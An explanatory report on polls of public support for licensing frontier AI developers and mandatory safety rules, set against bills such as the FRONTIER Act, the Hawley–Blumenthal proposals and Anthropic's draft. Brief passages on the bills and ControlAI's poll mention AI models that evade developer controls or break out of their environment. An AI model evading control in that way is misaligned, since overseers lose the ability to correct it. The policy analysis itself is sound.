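# Public support for licensing frontier AI developers and for mandatory safety rules in democracies

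## What licensing and mandatory safety rules would require of AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, legislators have proposed many kinds of binding safety rules for these companies, and pollsters have asked the public about them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mostly from North America and Europe and found general support for governing AI, across a wide range of approaches. This support needs careful interpretation because regulation includes both laws that make a company publish its safety plan and laws that forbid it to release a model without a permit, and plenty of people might want one and not the other.

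A mandatory safety regime is any set of binding safety duties on developers, such as testing, audits or disclosure. A licensing regime is a narrower kind of law that bars developers from building or releasing certain models without a permit, which the government can refuse or withdraw.

### From promises to prohibition

Legislators and researchers have mostly proposed seven kinds of rule. The table lists them roughly in order of how much power they give the state. Most bills combine several of them.

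| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | What follows refusal or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its own promises | The developer | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results, report incidents | The developer | Fines for silence or false statements |
| Mandatory testing | Put the model through set tests | The developer, once the tests are complete | Fines, and no lawful release of an untested model |
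| Independent audit | Open its models and practices to outside assessors | The developer, unless a bad finding brings the government in | Fines or an order to suspend |
| Pre-release approval | Show a public body that the model is safe | The public body, model by model | The model stays off the market |
| Developer's licence | Meet standing conditions before doing the work at all | The licensing body | The company loses the right to build or release |
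| Ban | Stay away from the prohibited systems | The legislature, in advance | Fines, forfeiture or prison |

US federal policy on AI under President Donald Trump rests mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to the Straits Times article *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is another pledge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early survey of the options, treats pledges as groundwork because they produce standards, and organisations able to check them, that a later law can use. It concludes that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for frontier models.

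The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill would require companies that train the largest models to publish certain facts about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and let independent verification organisations review their work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that carry out these audits. Developers themselves would not need a license, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

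The clearest example of mandatory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would run the tests, and any developer whose model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train would have to take part. Developers would hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. The tests would look for risks such as loss of human control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. Developers could not lawfully deploy a model without complying, and would face a steep fine for each day of violation.

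Anthropic drafted a bill in 2026 that relies on independent evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill (a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls) would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The potential harm would have to exceed $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The Straits Times reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

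*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a pre-release approval system, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. A power to block models is weaker, because a model is released unless an official acts to stop it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a blocking power in their draft, together with a duty of care.

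The strictest of these proposals is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems able to outperform people at most intellectual tasks, or to destroy humanity or take control away from it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. For advanced models below that threshold, companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute them, and the department would have to approve each model before deployment. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The secretary in charge could change the threshold for an "advanced" model as the technology changed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train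 AI Models*. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, a new threshold would need a vote of Congress. Poll respondents who say they favour "the superintelligence ban" may not know that the bill also includes licensing.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley licence

The best-known American licensing proposal is older than all these bills. In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, then the chair and senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published an outline for a federal AI law. The text released by Blumenthal's office begins with a licensing requirement.

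The outline would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It does not place this body inside any existing agency. To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that sought a licence. It would also track the technology and its economic effects, including on employment, and run a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing its regulator. State attorneys general might share enforcement.

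These conditions apply to the company and its procedures. A developer with good programmes in all four areas would seem to qualify, whatever its next model could do. The outline sets no level of safety that a model must reach, no deadline for a decision, and no specific penalty for working without a licence. Its liability provisions cover harm already done. The oversight body could take enforcement action, and injured people could sue, when a model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. A statute would have had to set the missing safety level, deadline and penalty, and the result could have been anything from a registration requirement with audits to a strict permit.

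*Certified Safe* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the Senate that year that his company supported assessing risks before deployment as part of licensing requirements. It also quotes Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, telling senators "we need a licensing regime". Two years later, Blumenthal and Hawley's own bill proposed much weaker measures than licensing, namely tests by the Energy Department and a plan for permanent oversight.

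A licensing law must specify when a developer needs a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. Many high-risk industries already require deployment licences. The argument for also requiring a development licence is that a model can pose risks before release. Thieves can steal it from the company's computers, staff and contractors may already be using it, and some models may never go on public sale because the company uses them internally to make other products. Development licences are less common, but similar rules exist in other fields. American law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Nuclear power plants need a construction permit and then an operating licence. *Constitutional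 Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites this example in arguing that a similar scheme for AI would survive a challenge in the American courts.

### Drug approval and the default of "no"

When pollsters explain government approval of AI to the public, they often compare it to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States.

*New drugs*, the U.S. Code section on drug approval, prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. To apply, a company must submit full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. According to *Step 4*, a public FDA guide, specialists each review their part of the application, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision. Reviewing a complete application takes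 6 to 10 months. The agency can also require the company to do more studies.

The grounds for refusing a drug matter most for the comparison with AI. Under the U.S. Code, the government must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they do not show that it is safe, or if there is "insufficient information" to tell. The government withdraws approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing, when new evidence undermines the case for the drug, and it can suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health. A company that loses can appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but the court must accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Before testing a drug on people, a company must report its plans to the government and wait 30 days, and the government can halt the trial at any time after that.

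Congress built the drug approval system in stages, after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the 1938 law that followed required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug and could not check whether it worked. *Certified Safe* recounts how the birth defects caused by thalidomide, mostly outside the United States, led Congress in 1962 to extend the period to 180 days and require clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

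Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model and the test results are unclear. If the law only requires testing, the developer may release the model. Under Anthropic's draft it may also release the model, unless officials persuade a judge that a grave and imminent danger exists. Under a rule copied from drug law, it may not release the model until it has produced better evidence. All three rules could require the same tests, but they differ in whether release is allowed by default, and therefore in who bears the burden of uncertainty and delay. A slow or understaffed regulator is convenient for the developer if release is allowed by default, but can stop its business if release requires approval.

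Advocates of licensing think the stakes justify this. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that insurance and lawsuits depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* is sympathetic to licences but sets out several serious doubts. Rules made too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Heavy requirements favour large incumbents and can slow safety research, and a regulator that lacks expertise may come to depend on the companies it oversees. In 2023 the paper considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, and possibly excessive for the models of that time.

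The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. The FDA judges whether a medicine is safe for the use on its label, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test, and new behaviour can appear after release. *Certified Safe*, which draws mainly on aircraft certification, expresses optimism that a regulator could handle the number of applications, since few companies can afford to train such models. It expresses more concern about whether anyone can write a complete list of safety requirements and devise reliable experiments to test each one. A survey respondent who hears "like the FDA" probably pictures an agency that knows how to do its tests, but much of that knowledge is still missing for AI.

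### How a poll measures support

A poll estimates a population's views from a sample. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often online. The pollster picks respondents from it and gives some answers more weight than others, so that the mix of ages, education and other traits resembles the population. This is far cheaper, and it works well if the volunteers think like other people of the same age and education, which nobody can fully verify. In a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023, most of them academic, Dreksler and colleagues found that 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or weighting.

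The margin of error says how far chance alone is likely to move a result. At the usual 95% confidence level, for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen respondents, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A poll of 1,000 respondents with support at 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250, such as one party's younger voters, the margin is about 6 points. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 has a margin of a little over 4 points, so a rise from 60% to 63% may only be sampling error. These figures assume a random sample. Weighting widens the true margin (the design effect), and the formula doesn't account for biased question wording or a panel whose members differ from the public.

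Most survey questions about AI policy ask whether respondents support or oppose a single proposal, so the answers partly reflect some people's habit of agreeing with whatever they hear (acquiescence). A forced-choice question asks respondents to choose between two policies. YouGov asked American voters one in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. YouGov told them that some policymakers want the government to regulate AI because industry will move too quickly, while others say that industry has more expertise and should regulate itself. Dreksler and colleagues report that 57% chose government regulation, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure.

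Many other surveys would have missed the quarter who were unsure. Only 11% of the questions in the database offered a "don't know" answer, and without one people tend to answer anyway. Ipsos, a polling company, found in 2022 that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician it had invented. Few people have thought about who should approve an AI model, so a poll without a "don't know" option will probably record many opinions formed on the spot.

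Even a poll with a sound sample and fair answer options may not be about licensing. Most of the governance questions that Dreksler and colleagues list concern regulation in general, careful management, or safety testing, and only a few mention a licence. Even those can be hard to interpret. A question about an agency "like the FDA" to regulate AI may leave unclear whether the agency would approve each model or only supervise the companies. In July 2023, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a single proposal to require licences, evaluations and audits for AI producers, and 64% were in favour. Voters could not support the audits without also supporting the licences.

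## Which polls ask about a licence or government approval, and what they find

YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 71% supported a licensing regime. Few pollsters have published a figure for licensing separately from other rules.

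Several other policies in the survey were more popular. Support was 87% for a "safety regime" for AI development and 82% for mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the British government body that tests new models. It was 76% for monitoring large computing clusters and 74% for making the institute a regulator. YouGov also found 75% support for banning AI that could break out of its environment, 63% for banning AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% for banning smarter-than-human AI.

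ControlAI's summary gives only the share in favour of each policy, without the questions or the shares who opposed it or didn't know. The 29% who didn't favour licensing could therefore be mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion. An earlier YouGov poll for the same group allows a rough estimate. In ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 78% supported a global watchdog for AI, 8% opposed it and 14% did neither. If the 29% divided in the same proportion, about 11% opposed licensing and 18% were unsure. But opposition to licensing may well be higher, because a licence is a more specific proposal than a watchdog.

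The missing wording also makes the 87% hard to interpret. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, which first reported the poll, gives the same percentage for a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. This is presumably the same question, but a "safety regime" could mean almost any binding rule, including a duty to publish test results. A duty to prove safety, like the one in drug law, could be even stricter than the Blumenthal–Hawley licence, which depends on a company's procedures. So if TIME described the question accurately, respondents gave their highest support to one of the strictest rules in the survey.

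The 74% support for making the institute a regulator is similarly hard to interpret, because respondents may have been endorsing the institute, the new power or a pledge that the Labour Party made before the 2024 election. TIME describes the result as support for the pledge. At the time of the poll, the institute could test models before release, but it could not force a company to change a model or rule that one was too dangerous.

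ControlAI campaigns for these policies, and it released the results alongside a statement in which 16 British lawmakers called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The results could still be accurate, but ControlAI has an incentive to describe its proposals attractively, and nobody can check how it described the licence without the questions.

### American questions about permission and proof

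In the United States, the July 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used the word "license", but bundled licences with evaluations and audits. Only 13% opposed the package, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, but this is weak evidence about opinion on any one part of it. Published questions about a licence are even harder to find outside Britain and the United States.

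AIPI later asked about government certification instead of a licence. It surveyed 1,228 people through online panels from 19 to 21 January 2025 for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, and asked which of two approaches they preferred. Under "safety mandates", companies developing advanced AI would have to meet safety and security standards, and they "could only release the model once a government oversight board certifies" that they had accounted for extreme risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Under "no regulation", the law would put no requirements on AI systems or their producers, and users alone would be responsible for illegal uses. Safety mandates were preferred by 73% of respondents and no regulation by 7%, while 20% were unsure. Support for safety mandates was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans.

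A certificate that a company must have before release amounts to pre-release approval, so the wording is strong. But people who wanted mandatory safety standards without a government board had to choose between the board and no rules at all, and most of them presumably chose the board. The option's label may also have raised support, since few people oppose safety. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* treats the 73% as support for both the standards and the approval. More accurately, 73% preferred the two together to an unregulated industry.

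AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports an earlier poll in which 80% of voters favoured an approach with mandatory safety measures and 24% favoured a non-restrictive one. AIPI describes the mandatory approach as including government certification of new models. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some voters must have favoured both approaches rather than choosing between them. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 poll, 65% preferred required government review of advanced models before release, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The required-review option did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly.

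The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025 for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. It asked whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 76% answered yes, 12% no and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters, 79% answered yes.

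This short question is about a single measure, includes an "unsure" option, and clearly puts the burden of proof on the company. It leaves out who would judge the proof. One respondent might imagine a federal agency with the power to refuse approval, and another a company that publishes its test results and goes ahead. The question also covers every AI company, including those that make spam filters, so it cannot show that people want special rules for frontier developers.

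The survey results list the proof-of-safety question directly after one on whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, which gave the examples of developing biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. If Bullfinch asked the questions in that order, the earlier one probably raised the 76% figure. When a later question asked respondents to choose, 54% considered more government oversight more important "even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. So at least 22% of the sample would require proof of safety but did not choose more oversight when the question mentioned slower progress.

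Academics and AI companies have also asked similar questions. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 79% support for a government test before AI programs go into use. Anthropic (2026) published results from a much larger survey, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It found that 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. The British figure for licensing is also 71%, but the two figures measure different things, because Anthropic's published results include no question about a licence.

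In the item closest to licensing in Anthropic's survey, respondents chose the three things that would do most to ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm was chosen by 47%, putting safety before growth by 44%, and independent watchdogs "with real power" by 29%. Someone who left out the watchdogs may still support a regulator with strong powers when a pollster proposes one, but care more about being able to sue.

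### A power to block releases

Verasight, an American polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and paid for the work itself. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) includes the wording of each question and the full range of answers. Respondents considered three possible regulations:

- Companies would have to publish the results of safety testing for their most powerful systems. 89% were in favour and 11% against.
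- Companies would have to let independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment. 89% were in favour and 12% against (the figures are rounded).
- The federal government would have "authority to block the release of an AI system" if the system turned out to pose a risk. 81% were in favour and 19% against.

Verasight's July summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), puts support for the power to block at 80%, probably rounded from a figure close to 80.5%. Support differed little by party, at 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

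These are among the highest figures in any poll on AI rules, partly because respondents could strongly support, support, oppose or strongly oppose each rule, but could not say they were unsure. Other surveys suggest that many would have done so. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a 2025 question that included a "not sure" option, which 17% chose, while 67% favoured the pause and 16% opposed it.

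A later question in the June 2026 survey provides better evidence. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. This time respondents could say they were not sure, and 35% did, while 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. A power to block is a final say in a safety dispute, or very close to it, yet 81% supported the power to block and only 49% gave the government the final say. Excluding the unsure raises the government's share to 77%, close to the figure for the power to block. The public seems to lean heavily towards the government, but about a third of the 81% might have said they were not sure if they could.

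The same survey shows how much support this format can produce for a drastic idea. Verasight told half the respondents that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the public, and 69% supported this. When the question named Bernie Sanders instead, 64% of the other half supported it. Most Americans may really want this, but the proposal goes much further than stopping the release of a risky model, and few respondents can have given it much thought before. Since even this proposal got 64% to 69%, the 81% support for a power to block is less remarkable than it first appears.

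The wording of the question also raises support for the power to block. It assumes that somebody has already found a risk, and finding one is usually the hardest part of a regulator's job. It does not specify how serious the risk must be or who must find it. It describes a veto rather than a system of approval, so a respondent could support the veto and still oppose a licence.

Verasight also asked about rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 9% of respondents thought the companies had designed these proposals primarily to protect the public, while 43% thought they were primarily meant to benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. Another 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were not sure or did not know enough to judge.

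The question was about motives, so it does not show whether people would support or oppose the rules. The distinction matters because companies have proposed some of the measures that the public likes. Anthropic, for example, has called for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous AI deployments. These proposals are close to two of the three rules in Verasight's list. Most respondents would presumably support those rules while doubting the company's reasons for proposing them. Licensing is more open to this suspicion than disclosure is, because critics say a licence would keep competitors out. Opponents of a licensing bill could use that argument, and Verasight's survey does not measure how well it would work.

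### Whether support falls as the state's power grows

If people are happy for companies to publish test results but uneasy about the government deciding what companies may release, support should fall as proposals give the state more power. Comparing different polls cannot settle this, because they differ in date, sample and answer options as well as in the proposed rule. Comparing questions within one survey removes those other differences.

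In the ControlAI and Verasight surveys, a licence or a power to block had less support than other safety rules. In Britain, support for the licence was 16 points lower than for the safety regime and 11 points lower than for mandatory testing. In the United States, support for the power to block was 8 points lower than for disclosure or independent review. The gap in strong support was slightly wider, with 45% strongly supporting the power to block, compared with 55% for disclosure and 53% for independent review.

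Chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps of this size. When the same people answer both questions, the margin of error on the gap depends on how many of them support one rule and not the other. If *b* is the share who support only the more popular rule and *c* is the share who support only the less popular one, then

margin = 1.96 × √( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

The published results don't include *b* and *c*, but the totals set upper limits on them. In the British survey, *b* can be at most 29% and *c* at most 13%, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is at most about 2.5 points before allowing for weighting. The margin on Verasight's 8-point gap is at most about 3 points, including the design effect implied by its published margin of error.

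AIPI's January 2025 poll found a larger drop in support, of 25 points, between approval by a board and a ban. AIPI offered each against the same "no regulation" option, and 73% chose safety mandates with certification by a board, while 48% chose a temporary ban on building AI systems larger than any in existence. The share choosing no regulation rose from 7% to 18%, and the share who were unsure from 20% to 34%. When respondents chose directly between the mandates and the ban, the mandates won by 58% to 20%. This is good evidence that a ban is less popular than strict regulation, but it is little help in judging whether a licence is less popular than milder rules, because every version of the mandates included the board.

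That leaves the British and Verasight comparisons, and in both, something besides the state's power changed between questions. Verasight asked about disclosure and independent review for companies' "most powerful" systems, but about blocking for any AI system. Independent evaluators would carry out the reviews, while the federal government would do the blocking. In Anthropic's survey, only 20% of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. So some respondents who opposed government blocking might have accepted an independent body with the same power.

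Support in the British results doesn't fall steadily as the state's power grows. A ban on AI that could escape its environment restricts developers more than a licence does, but it had slightly more support (75% against 71%). A ban on smarter-than-human AI had only 60%. Respondents seem to have reacted to how alarming each system sounded at least as much as to how far the state would go. If the 87% was for proof of safety before release, as TIME describes it, then both the 87% and the 71% are support for strict rules. The gap between them may exist because the word "safe" is more popular than the word "licence", which people also associate with fees and paperwork.

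Two questions in AIPI's poll show that wording can lower support this much without any new power over companies. The first asked whether Congress should authorise the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote voluntary standards, so that it would survive a change of administration; 56% were in favour and 12% opposed. The second asked about a bill that would do this and also set up testing facilities, prize competitions, shared datasets and international research; 47% were in favour, 16% opposed and the rest unsure. Support was 9 points lower even though the additions imposed nothing on developers, a slightly bigger drop than the one between independent review and the power to block. People may have been less sure about a longer list, or less persuaded because the second question left out most of the description of the institute's purpose.

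Stronger powers had the support of more than 70% of respondents, 8 to 16 points less than the most popular rules asked about alongside them. These results don't show how much of the gap came from the power itself. A proper test, which nobody has run yet, would keep the models, the risk and the responsible body the same, and vary only whether that body could receive a report, order a test, stop a release or refuse a licence. It would give each version to a different random group and include a "don't know" option.

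### What each result can show

People often quote these figures without the poll questions, and most of the mistakes come from treating support for one kind of rule as support for another. When a question combines two measures, the answers cannot show how many people support either one alone.

| Question | Result | Good evidence for | No evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, UK, January 2025: licensing regime | 71% support | Majority support for something described as licensing | The size of the opposition, or the terms people would accept |
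| ControlAI, same survey: safety regime | 87% support | Support for binding safety rules, possibly including proof of safety | Support for a licence |
| ControlAI, same survey: mandatory testing | 82% support | Compulsory tests by a government institute | A power to stop models that fail |
| ControlAI, same survey: ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% support | Majority support for that ban | Support for licensing less capable systems |
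| AIPI, US, July 2023: licences, evaluations and audits | 64% support, 13% oppose | Support for the package | Support for licences alone |
| AIPI, US, January 2025: safety standards and board approval, or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% unsure | Preference for the package over no regulation | Support for board approval alone, or preference for it over milder rules |
| Demand Progress, US, September 2025: proof of safety before release | 76% yes, 12% no, 12% unsure | Putting the burden of proof on companies | Approval by a government body, or special rules for frontier developers |
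| Verasight, US, June 2026: disclosure and independent review | 89% support for each | Duties to publish test results and accept outside review | A power to refuse release |
| Verasight, same survey: federal power to block | 81% support, 19% oppose | A veto over systems found to pose a risk | A rule that every model needs permission |

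## How question wording and sampling change the result

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked American voters about federal oversight of AI eight times in one survey. A majority favoured oversight every time, ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), concludes that support persists across framings. But the level of support varied by 19 points, mostly because the questions differed, since the same people gave all eight answers within two days.

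AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are meant to catch respondents who click without reading. The table uses AIPI's published toplines, which give the overall results and the full question wording. The party figures match the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break down each answer by group.

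| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
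| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Support or oppose: a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Support or oppose: a formal review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Support or oppose: government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The highest figure, 78%, is the share who preferred standards to no regulation, an option few people want. When the alternative was standards that companies write and check themselves, 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose the company-run ones. Someone who likes standards but distrusts the government could easily have been in both the 78% and the 24%.

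According to AIPI's toplines, the question behind the 78% figure mentioned no drawback of regulation, while its option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. This contradicts the AIPI report's claim that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Six of the eight questions did include an argument for each side, and support on those ranged from 59% to 71%.

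Government testing, which companies were already accepting voluntarily, had the lowest support, 12 points below a bill that would make tests compulsory. One possible reason is who was behind each proposal. AIPI described the testing as something the federal government was already doing, which in June 2026 meant the Trump administration, and 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of Trump. It described the compulsory tests as a bill before Congress. The bill had 16 points more support than the government testing among Democrats and 7 points more among Republicans.

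A survey from a month earlier fits this explanation. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) described testing before release as a plan that President Trump was considering, and gave no argument against it. About 76% were in favour, compared with 65% of Republicans in AIPI's poll. Trump's name and the lack of a counterargument could both have raised the figure.

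The eight questions differ in several ways at once, and only an experiment that changed one phrase for a random half of the respondents could separate the effects of those differences. AIPI's report mentions "split-sample experiments" of this kind, but the crosstabs show about 1,007 respondents for each question, so everyone seems to have answered all eight.

### Support for a ban when the alternative changes

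AIPI also asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, to last until more research had proved the new systems safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

The two questions described the ban almost identically, so at least 42% of the sample must have preferred a ban to no rules without preferring it to standards. Their answers would be consistent if they ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. AIPI found a similar pattern when it asked about a ban on new local data centres. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

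The 63% figure for the AI ban would be the relevant one if Congress had to choose between a ban and doing nothing. Because several milder bills are already available, the 21% is a better guide to how many people prefer a ban to the other options. But the 21% has a weakness, because AIPI described standards that would prevent AI "from evading human control". People who want a ban often doubt that anyone knows how to write such standards, and they could not say so in their answers.

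The 71% of British adults who supported a licensing regime in ControlAI's poll may include many who would be just as happy with mandatory testing and no licence, and may also include some who would insist on the licence. A pollster could distinguish the two groups by making respondents choose between licensing and mandatory testing.

Leaving out milder options can make support for government approval of AI systems look almost unanimous. ARI asked its Republican respondents how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the FDA's, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve systems before release, and 9% chose "neither". There was no "not sure" option, and respondents who wanted something less, such as mandatory testing without approval, could only choose "neither". A campaigner could still add the first two figures and claim that 91% of Republicans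 want government approval.

### Party gaps and the real margin of error

When AIPI asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review before release, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When AIPI asked people to choose between a formal review and light-touch oversight, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. The gap between the parties was 2 points on the first question and 12 on the second, although the overall result hardly changed (65% and 68%).

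News reports used the result of the forced-choice question. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA TODAY article, reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans "would support" the formal review process, without mentioning that respondents had chosen it over light-touch oversight. Readers would have concluded that support differed by party, though the poll found no such gap when it actually asked about support.

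To judge whether a gap like this is real, it helps to know how much information the sample contains. A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of about 3.09 points when opinion is evenly split. AIPI gives its margin as 4.2 points. The difference comes from the design effect, which can be worked out from the two margins:

design effect = (4.2 / 3.09)² ≈ 1.85

effective sample = 1,007 / 1.85 ≈ 545

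Because of weighting, AIPI's 1,007 interviews are about as precise as 545 interviews with a simple random sample. AIPI interviewed only 55 Hispanic voters, about 5% of the sample, and weighted them up to 11%, so each counts about double. Another 18% of those interviewed didn't report voting in 2024, and AIPI weighted them down to about 5%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) publishes its design effect, so its poll can be used to check the method. For 1,320 adults and a design effect of 1.67, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.49 points, and Annenberg reports 3.48.

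The same calculation can be applied to each party. The 339 Republicans are worth about 183 random interviews, for a margin of about 7 points either way. The 362 Democrats are worth about 196, and their margin is also about 7 points. The margin on the gap between the parties is larger still, because both figures could be wrong:

margin on gap = √(7.2² + 7.0²) ≈ 10 points

This is for opinion close to 50%. For the shares in AIPI's poll it is mostly between 9 and 10 points.

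Only two of the eight oversight questions have a party gap larger than the margin of error. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose drug-style review over light-touch oversight, and 12 points more likely to favor a focus on safety review over a focus on AI opportunity. The 9-point Republican lead on national security testing is just within its margin of error. The other gaps, of 8 points or less, could easily be due to chance.

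Some partisan gaps in AIPI's survey are larger than its report says. The report calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap, but its own toplines show that 73% of Democrats chose the temporary ban over no regulation, compared with 56% of Republicans, a gap of 17 points. Majorities of both parties still favoured oversight in all eight questions, so the report is right that support crosses party lines.

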